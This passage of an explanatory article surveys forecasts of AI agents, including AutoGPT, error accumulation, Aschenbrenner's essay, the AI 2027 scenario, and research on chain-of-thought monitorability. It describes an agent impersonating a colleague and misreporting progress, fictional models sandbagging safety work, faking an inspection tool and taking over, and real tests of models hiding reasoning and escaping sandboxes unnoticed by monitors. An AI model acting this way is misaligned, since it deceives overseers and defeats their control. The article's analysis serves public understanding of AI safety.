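| 2026: hundreds of millions talk regularly to chatbots | Gives a rough number and a year | Right, and probably too low |
| 2026: assistants play video games with their users | Describes a particular product | Mostly wrong |

In an interview with Collier (2026), published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo himself points out that Cicero, the program that played Diplomacy, matched human players only while they didn't know they were playing against an AI. He also explains that he had not worked out what it would cost for a model to process a video game's constant stream of images, or how little revenue this would bring. Models still became able to play video games, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude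 Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and that Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours.

Kokotajlo says he correctly predicted that agents in 2025 would be able to browse the web and run for long periods. This is a little generous, because his entry for 2025 includes the longer running times but doesn't mention browsing, and assistants in his story don't work properly until 2026. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that filled in forms and placed orders through a web browser, in January 2025, so his story put this slightly too late.

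Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far*, graded every prediction for 2022 to 2024, including those on topics such as chips and propaganda. He judged 7 of 9 completely correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. He also rated their difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and every prediction he marked completely wrong was rated at least 3. Some of the success therefore came from safe statements such as "The hype is building". Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He considered the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of the most impressive, whereas Collier counted it as a miss.

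*What 2026 looks like* stops in 2026 because Kokotajlo found the next part hard to write. In a later note on the story, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He thought many readers who expected advanced AI to be decades away had found the published years reasonable without noticing where they led. OpenAI hired him about a year after the story came out, and the job limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and returned to the sequel, which became *AI 2027*.

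### AutoGPT and other early loops

Developers tried to build general agents in 2023, well ahead of Kokotajlo's timetable. On 30 March, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the video game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop. The user gave the agent a role, a main objective and up to five smaller goals. The model divided the work into tasks and carried them out with tools for browsing the web and managing files. AutoGPT soon became the top trending project on the software-sharing site GitHub. Someone used it to create ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, which reportedly researched nuclear weapons and tweeted insults about people.

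AutoGPT had a loop, tools and some memory, the main parts of later coding agents, but it rarely finished anything difficult. It made up facts and then relied on them. It often repeated the same task endlessly because it had lost track of having done it. When a journalist at *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address, it couldn't find the right one. It was also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input (about 750 English words), so a run of 50 calls with 4,000 tokens in each would cost at least $6 for input alone.

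These failures happened partly because nobody had trained the models for long tasks. They had learned mostly from internet text, where people publish finished work but almost never a complete record of a month's thinking, with its wrong turns and corrections. The models had therefore seen few examples of someone noticing a mistake halfway through a project and going back to fix it.

The other reason was that errors accumulated. A person using a chatbot can correct a wrong answer before asking the next question, but AutoGPT went on to its next step using the wrong answer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how this still happens in newer agents. A wrong ID or a missing filter stays in the agent's working material, and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The agent then makes local repairs without rechecking its assumptions, and can end up with results that are consistent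 but all wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

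### The arithmetic of accumulating errors

Suppose that a task needs N steps and that an agent gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent of one another and the agent never corrects them, the probability that the whole task succeeds is

p × p × … × p = pᴺ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. An improvement that would be hard to notice in a chatbot can therefore make an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

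If an agent has a small error rate ε per step, its chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/ε steps, which is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success. Agents could therefore seem to become useful quite suddenly, even if their reliability on single steps improves steadily.

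Developers can also reduce the error rate by changing how they divide the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces and has the model handle them one at a time. By the formula above, even a 50% chance of completing a million steps requires fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps. The method requires a task that can be divided this finely, and work such as planning a product launch is much harder to divide.

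Both assumptions in the formula are doubtful. Wang and colleagues collect several results that suggest errors are not independent, because one mistake makes the next more likely. In one coding scaffold, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of this gap may exist because difficult edits fail repeatedly. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which inserting wrong answers into a model's history made its later answers less accurate.

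The risk of failure can also fall as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time explained results on a set of research and engineering tasks. Under a constant risk, the success rate declines exponentially with task length, as in pᴺ. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk fell over time for every model. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant risk would give it about a 6% chance on a four-hour task, while the typical decline that Hamilton found would give it about 20%. Agents may also be less reliable on very short tasks than a constant risk would suggest.

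*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that it is useful to start by assuming errors are independent, but that researchers have not confirmed this as a law. It reports that runs tend either to go fine or to derail catastrophically, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

Recovery from errors changes the calculation most. If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Wang and colleagues also consider an agent that needs time to notice its errors. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an error present has a 5% chance of turning it into a permanent failure. Without repairs, the chance of being free of errors after 100 steps is about 5%. With a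 25% chance of repair at each step, it rises to about 60%. These numbers are illustrative. No agent can repair every mistake, since a payment or an email may be impossible to take back.

Agents often have the information they need to recover from an error. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed. But it suggests that giving an agent more information is not enough if the model hasn't learned to doubt its earlier work.

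### Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay about the coming decade of AI. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, and he extrapolated both trends. He expected a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", to turn chatbots into agents, and thought that models might learn to recover from errors with relatively little extra training.

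Unhobbling means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Most people would fail a hard mathematics problem if they had to answer instantly, but could do better with paper and time. Models likewise improved when developers let them write out their reasoning before answering. Tools, scaffolds, longer context windows and training on human ratings also helped. Aschenbrenner cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which all the systems used the same underlying GPT-4 model. The basic version completed 5% of a set of agent tasks, OpenAI's first release completed 20%, and a version with later training, better tools and a better scaffold completed nearly 40%.

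He identified three obstacles that remained. A model started each job like an employee in the first five minutes, knowing nothing about the company, and he thought very long context windows might solve this. It could use a few separate tools but could not operate a computer as a person does. It also couldn't think about one problem for long. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently on a problem, and compared this with a person who thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week:

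| Tokens used on one problem | Similar to a person working for | Increase over ChatGPT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

At that pace, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens, so a million tokens is about a month's work. Aschenbrenner argued that even if each token were no better than GPT-4's, using millions of them would be like giving a clever person months instead of minutes. He also pointed to the board game Hex, where a program with about 16 times as much computation during play could match one with about 10 times as much training. If language models worked the same way, going from minutes to months might be worth about as much as the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

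The table converts an amount of text into working time, but an agent also has to make good use of the text. AutoGPT could already generate tokens for as long as its user kept paying. Aschenbrenner noted that a model "goes off the rails or gets stuck" after a while. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to check their work, make plans and try other solutions. Much of his case for agents by 2027 depended on this training being fairly easy.

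With all three obstacles gone, a company would have what he called a "drop-in remote worker". It would join like a new employee, read the shared documents, message colleagues, attend video calls, and work independently for weeks to complete a project. Companies have to reorganise work to get value from a weaker system, but they could give this one existing jobs. He therefore thought the remote worker might arrive while businesses were still adapting to earlier models, and that AI's economic value could then jump.

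Aschenbrenner admitted that the uncertainty was large, since developers might run out of training data, or unhobbling might stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's AGI timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

By mid-2026, three of the essay's main forecasts were on track. Computing power and algorithms had improved at roughly the pace he described, and investment had exceeded his projections. He had also expected models to overtake college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and they did well on tests of professional work. GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 80% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

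His clearest mistake was to expect freely downloadable models to fall far behind. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. Revenue was also lower than he had suggested. He had sketched an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. Two forecasts were still open: that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, and that the US government would start its own AGI project in 2027 or 2028. It was too early to judge his claims about later years. High benchmark scores support his view of how fast models would improve, but benchmarks use defined tasks and don't test whether a model could manage a loosely described project for weeks, as the remote worker would have to.

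### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a scale of progress towards AGI that followed a similar order of development. TechCentral republished Bloomberg's report of the meeting, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gave the short definitions from an internal document.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Conversation in ordinary language |
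| 2 | Reasoners | Solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Taking actions on a user's behalf, for several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Helping with invention, or producing new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | Doing the work of a whole organization |

OpenAI's leaders told employees that its systems were at level 1 and close to level 2. The order of the levels implies that an AI should be good at reasoning before anyone relies on it to act for long periods. On this scale, AutoGPT was an attempt to build a level 3 system from a level 1 model.

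Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI does not appear on the scale. The omission mattered commercially because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft did not cover AGI and left it to OpenAI's board to decide when the company had achieved it. Axios noted that no level mentions an AI acting on its own initiative either.

The definitions were also too loose to make clear when OpenAI had reached a level. The internal document required agents only to "take actions", which Operator did in January 2025, six months after the meeting. But Bloomberg's description required agents to work for several days, while Operator usually ran errands such as booking an appointment.

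## April 2025: how AI 2027 describes the change, stage by stage

AI 2027 opens with agents slightly better than Operator. In its mid-2025 entry, "Stumbling Agents", companies advertise a "personal assistant" that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet, and that asks before it buys anything. The AI Futures Project expected most people to be reluctant at first to let agents spend money unsupervised, but thought automatic approval of small purchases would become normal over the next few years as the agents proved reliable. By September 2027 in the scenario, an AI called Agent-4 handles much of the daily running of the company that built it, and the people there can barely follow its work.

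Most of the change takes place inside AI research. AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on agents that can speed up its own research, because each one can help build the next.

### 2025–2026: agents that need a manager

In AI 2027, the assistants of mid-2025 struggle to find regular users. Social media fills with stories of bungled tasks, and the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents do better. They take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack, as an employee would, and can make large code changes without help, which in some cases saves a programmer hours or days of work. To answer a single question, a research agent may search the internet for 30 minutes.

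AI 2027 forecast benchmark scores for these early stages that anyone could check. It predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026. For comparison, Operator had scored 38%, and a skilled non-expert scored about 70%.

OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it a few months later. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but it does badly at long tasks, even simple ones such as beating a video game it has never played. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". A manager can get a day's work out of it by splitting the work into small pieces, which keeps errors from accumulating. Because someone has to divide the work and check the results, people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal by late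 2026, while the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

### What a progress multiplier of 1.5 means

Inside OpenBrain, Agent-1 speeds up research on algorithms by 50%. The scenario expresses this as an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5:

multiplier = (time the same progress would take without AI) / (time it takes with AI)

With a multiplier of 1.5, one week yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half would without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to finish, so an agent that writes code ten times faster doesn't produce a multiplier of ten.

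The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into ability. The forecasters attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in computing power, which agents don't speed up in the scenario. A multiplier of m therefore makes overall progress roughly (m + 1)/2 times as fast. For example, a multiplier of 1.5 makes it 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 10 makes it about 5.5 times as fast.

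The multiplier is also a relative speed. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year with human researchers alone, then at a multiplier of 100 it would halve every 3.65 days until the AIs reached physical limits. If human researchers would have reached those limits in five to ten years, the AIs would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

Outsiders would find this number hard to check, because nobody can watch the same company do the same research without AI. It is nevertheless the number that links the stages of the story:

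| Date and system | What it can do alone | Who sets and checks its work | Copies | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, assistants and coding agents | Errands, and code changes that can save hours or days | Users set each task and confirm purchases | Not given | Not given |
| 2026, Agent-1 | Well-specified coding problems | People divide the work into small pieces and manage it closely | Not given | 1.5, later 2 |
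| January 2027, Agent-2 | Research engineering, almost as well as top experts | Each researcher manages a team of copies | Thousands | 3 |
| March 2027, Agent-3 | Any coding task | Human engineers manage teams of copies, and Agent-2 helps to check them | 200,000 | 4 |
| June 2027, Agent-3 | Most of the research | AI managers direct AI staff, with high-level feedback from the best humans | 250,000 | 10, then 25 by August |
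| September 2027, Agent-4 | AI research, better than any human | Agent-4 runs daily operations and Agent-3 monitors it | 300,000 | 50 |

### January 2027: every researcher manages a team

Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering, which means designing experiments and making them work. It is much weaker at research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff in that skill. Each researcher therefore becomes the manager of a team of Agent-2 copies, deciding what to look into while the copies do most of the rest.

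OpenBrain gets this far by training on long tasks. It pays people to record themselves solving long problems, which provides the records of long projects that AutoGPT's model lacked. AI Futures Project puts the cost at $4 billion a year, equivalent to 20,000 full-time workers each working 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour. Agent-1 also helps produce and filter artificial training data. OpenBrain then trains Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks.

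OpenBrain never really finishes training the model, and updates it every day using data that the previous day's version generated. Companies in 2025 trained a model, tested it and released it, perhaps with small updates later. When a model changes daily, the results of a safety test apply to a version the company has already replaced.

OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and tried to survive on its own, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The test doesn't show whether Agent-2 would do this. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, partly because of this finding and partly because it would rather use Agent-2 for its own research. Only about 200 employees, 50 government officials and the Chinese spies who steal the model in February know what it can do.

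In AI 2027, the most important changes from January 2027 happen inside one company, and the public sees nothing as capable until July. This secrecy would make the forecast harder to check as it unfolds.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

In March, two research breakthroughs turn Agent-2's successor into something much stronger. One of them is a training method called iterated distillation and amplification, which works like this:

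1. Start with a model, M₀, and spend far more computing power than usual on each problem. M₀ can think for longer, use tools, or make many attempts in parallel, and a thorough evaluation then picks out the best results. This expensive combination is the amplified model, Amp(M₀).
2. Train a new model, M₁, to produce what Amp(M₀) produced, but quickly and cheaply. This is the distillation.
3. Amplify M₁ in the same way, distil the result into M₂, and keep going.

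Suppose M₀ solves one kind of programming problem in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of twenty will succeed. Tests identify any successful attempts, and training on them makes the model more likely to write something similar the first time. Once the trained model, M₁, solves such problems in, say, 60% of attempts, twenty attempts from it can solve harder problems that M₀ would almost never solve.

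AlphaGo improved in a similar way. It searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its network's first guess. Training then taught the network to guess those moves immediately, so the next search started from better guesses.

The method requires telling good results from bad ones, and a research report has no tests to pass. In AI 2027, models can judge such work well enough by early 2027 that the method improves them at many other tasks. Much of the later story depends on that assumption. If a judge can't distinguish a sound report from one that only looks sound, it will reward both, and each round will make the model better at producing reports that only look sound.

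In AI 2027, Agent-3 at first sometimes invents data, and it uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting. OpenBrain trains it to be honest, and it does these things less often. Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning problems, where researchers know the right answers. On other tasks, they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

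The new tasks make judging even harder. OpenBrain gives a thousand copies of the model a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and tells them to work together. The instructions include the line "The more impressive it is, the higher your score." A single score covers the work of all thousand copies, so credit assignment is far harder than it was for one agent taking forty steps.

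### Why 200,000 superhuman coders make research only four times faster

AI 2027 calls Agent-3 a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does any coding task the best AI-company engineer does, faster and more cheaply. It places this milestone in March 2027 by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AIs can finish. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies, which the scenario treats as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier for algorithmic progress rises only from 3 to 4, although this workforce would equal 1.5 million of the best coders at normal speed if speed and numbers were interchangeable.

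One reason is that a large part of AI research isn't coding. Somebody still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, and Agent-3 isn't yet as good at this as OpenBrain's best people. This skill, called research taste, is hard to train because it can take months to find out whether a choice was good, and there are few examples to learn from.

Experiments also take time on chips. If a test model takes a week to train on the available chips, it takes a week whether a person wrote the code in a month or an agent wrote it in an hour. OpenBrain has far more coders than before but not far more chips, so experiments are delayed until chips are free.

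Extra coders also become less useful as their number grows. Once the first hundred have taken the most valuable jobs, the fifty-thousandth has to find one that the others haven't done and that doesn't depend on their unfinished work.

Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human approvals, can be used to check the fourfold estimate. If coding becomes 30 times faster and everything else stays the same, research speeds up fourfold only if coding used to take about 78% of the time. If it used to take half, research speeds up slightly less than twofold. Fourfold is therefore a fairly generous estimate, unless abundant coding also makes experiments more productive, for instance by catching bugs before they waste a week of computation. The AI Futures Project calls the figure an "uncertain best guess".

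The size of the workforce is just as uncertain. Equating 200,000 copies with 50,000 coders implies four copies per coder, but a footnote gives a ratio of roughly eight. The figure of "30 times human speed" also depends on how fast people think. AI 2027 assumes 10 words a second, about eight times the 100 tokens a minute Aschenbrenner assumed.

### Neuralese: reasoning in vectors instead of text

The other breakthrough changes how the model reasons. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes once through the network's layers, from first to last, as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. But only the token itself goes from the last layer back to the first. If a chain of reasoning needs more steps than the network has layers, the model has to write part of it down, as a chain of thought, and then read it back.

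AI Futures Project compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing notes to remember what is going on. The notes hold very little. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits,

which is about as much information as a single number in one of the network's vectors. Each vector contains thousands of such numbers. With neuralese, the network passes the whole vector back to its early layers, which could carry over 1,000 times more information. For example, a vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 64,000 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much as a token. This is the most it could hold, and a model would not necessarily use all of it well.

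Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of vectors, whereas earlier agents kept notes in text files. All the agents in a company can share some of these memories.

Researchers at Meta had published a version of the idea in 2024, but as far as the forecasters knew, no leading company had used it in its best models. They thought this was because it made training less efficient. In ordinary training, a network can predict every word of "This is an example" at once, because the whole sentence is already known. With neuralese, it would need the vector from each word before starting the next, so it would have to process the sentence one word at a time. They expected the trade-off to be much better by April 2027, because techniques would have improved and companies would do more of their training after the text-prediction stage.

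This would make the model's work much harder to check, because people can often see what a model is trying to do by reading its chain of thought in English, but they can't read a list of 4,000 numbers. So OpenBrain's researchers have to ask Agent-3 to translate its own thoughts, or study the vectors with tools that reveal only a little. By September, Agent-3, whose job is to monitor Agent-4, can't understand Agent-4's vectors either.

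The forecasters were not sure that neuralese would arrive on time, and suggested two substitutes that would affect the story in much the same way. Models might learn to think in an artificial language that people can't follow. Or companies might train the English reasoning to look nice, and the models would get good at passing messages that look harmless to a monitor. The forecasters wrote that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English, people would notice unwanted aims much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

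### What models could do without visible reasoning by December 2026

In July 2025, three months after AI 2027 came out, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described readable reasoning as an opportunity to check AIs for the intent to misbehave (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. By September 2026 it was weakening at OpenAI, where co-author Jakub Pachocki was chief scientist. Safety researchers observed that the company's new model, Astra, seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, and Pachocki warned against a race into "unmonitorability", according to Constantin (*Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

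The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has measured changes in how easily AI systems can be monitored. Developers commonly have one AI review another's actions and the text in which it plans them, as AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

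According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

The Institute measured how much a model can work out without written notes, which is different from neuralese. In AI 2027, OpenBrain redesigns the network so that vectors replace the notes, and people lose sight of the model's reasoning within about a month. The ability the Institute measured increases as models get better in ordinary ways. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to the network's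 design also help. None of these results show that a company has begun passing vectors back as Agent-3 does.

The change also came earlier than in AI 2027, and it is less complete. In the scenario, Agent-3 can reason in vectors for as long as a project lasts. A real model can do forty minutes of a student's work without writing down its reasoning, which is a lot, but on a long project it still has to write much of its reasoning down. AISI therefore considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour would take a lot of reasoning or would be hard to hide.

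A second result is closer to one of the forecasters' substitutes, English reasoning that looks harmless. When researchers told recent models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning, the models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this kind of control. A company could therefore make its models better at hiding their reasoning without training them to make it look nice.

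Monitors that can't rely on a model's reasoning have to judge it by its actions. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only what they did. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, whose maker AISI did not name. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and the researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

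### June to September 2027: AI directs the research

People at OpenBrain first fall behind in checking the AI's work. In April 2027, they need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. They hand part of the checking to Agent-2, which keeps the workload manageable but means a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

By June most of the staff have nothing useful to add, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers still contribute ideas about what to study, but the AIs often reply with a report showing that they tested the idea three weeks ago and it didn't work. The researchers work in shifts around the clock, and after a night's sleep they wake up to find that the AIs have made another week's worth of progress.

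At this point 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write and test code on their own, in what the story describes as a corporation of AIs with its own divisions and managers. OpenBrain uses a quarter of its computing power to run their experiments, and the results go up the chain to a human. Algorithmic progress is 10 times as fast as it would be without AI. Research would still slow by half if OpenBrain removed people completely.

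OpenBrain also begins to consult Agent-3 about strategy, such as how to divide its resources and how to deal with the government. Managers are sceptical at first, but they defer to Agent-3 more and more as its advice on short-term decisions turns out well. Drexler had expected leaders to use AI to generate options but make strategic decisions themselves. That is still the formal arrangement at OpenBrain, but Agent-3 gains influence because people stop disagreeing with its advice.

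In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini to the public. The model costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 but is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The entry, titled "The Cheap Remote Worker", describes a product that closely resembles Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. By October, AIs do a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024.

In September OpenBrain completes Agent-4. A single copy, running at human speed, is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year of work every week. Progress on algorithms becomes only about 50 times faster, because even this workforce has to wait for experiments. The forecasters compare OpenBrain's human staff to a board of directors, who hear about the company's work but don't do it.

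If each multiplier in AI 2027 holds until the next one replaces it, the first nine months of 2027 contain about 113 months of algorithmic progress at the pace expected without AI help. Two thirds of that progress happens in August and September, so the scenario's speed depends mostly on its last and least certain multipliers. AI Futures Project based its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and says that later events are much harder to predict. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. AI Futures Project thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, which would take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

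Agent-4 is also in charge of OpenBrain's computer security. Copies of Agent-3 check every line of code Agent-4 writes, but AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that if OpenBrain used 1% of its computing power for monitoring, it could cover only about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

### The vote on Agent-4

Agent-4 has acquired aims that OpenBrain did not intend, because its training rewarded success at tasks much more than honesty. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve those aims instead of OpenBrain's written rules. Agent-3 notices that when researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do it badly. Other tools show that Agent-4 is often processing ideas about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design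 a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. Company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. The story divides when the committee has to decide whether the company can keep using Agent-4.

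In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously. By November it has built Agent-5, and 400,000 copies of it work together through a shared memory. People can still read all the code Agent-5 writes, but they can't understand it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because the models between it and Agent-5 cost more to run than Agent-5, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor.

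The committee still has to approve each increase in Agent-5's independence, much as the user of a shopping assistant approved each purchase in 2025. But the committee now bases its decisions on evidence that Agent-5 has prepared. This includes a fake tool for inspecting AI models, which gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. By December, senior officials and members of Congress who have access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day. In this ending, the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

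In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and investigate. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, catches the model lying and shuts it down. It then builds new models that reason in readable English. These eventually become superintelligent too, but humans stay in control of them.

The AI Futures Project first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible outcome. They later wrote the slowdown ending to show the most likely way for people to keep control from the same starting point. The forecasters prefer the decision to slow down, but they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, and they disagree with many of the choices people make in both endings.

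## 2025–2026: scenarios in which the change is slower, limited or refused

Both endings of AI 2027 lead to superintelligence, and in both, agents inside one company do most of the work of creating it. Other writers expect the change from tool to agent to take decades or stop partway. Some think people should refuse to build general agents, or should hold them at a fixed level for years.

### Agents that spread at the speed of institutions

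The best-known alternative came out about two weeks after AI 2027, by coincidence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to appear. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their definition of "tool" is broader than Karnofsky's because it includes agents, provided that people and organisations decide what those agents may do.

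The essay separates four stages that AI 2027 tends to combine. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a conference talk based on the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. Language models were the invention and AI code editors the product. Early users make simple apps with these editors. In the last stage, software changes because people can have programs made to suit them.

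Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but a hospital still has to find out whether the model is reliable, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Some institutions hardly change at all. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

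Reliability is a particular obstacle for agents because doing a task correctly every time is much harder than doing it once in a demonstration. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, quotes their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

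Developers often discover such faults only when people use a product, so slow adoption also slows invention. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, needed three hours of games against itself to play chess better than any human. Waymo's cars took about two decades to develop because they had to learn from real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess. Much of what employees know about how their company operates is not written down, so no laboratory can train a model on it.

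The two scenarios disagree most about whether AI research can run far ahead of the rest of the economy. In AI 2027, slow adoption elsewhere doesn't stop OpenBrain because its agents get their feedback inside the company, so Agent-4 can exist before an ordinary hospital has adopted Agent-1. Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario therefore requires limits on how far research can get ahead, as well as slow adoption. They believe these limits exist because an AI can't remove the external constraints on building and deploying powerful systems by improving its own design. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

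### Who stays in control, and why competition might not matter

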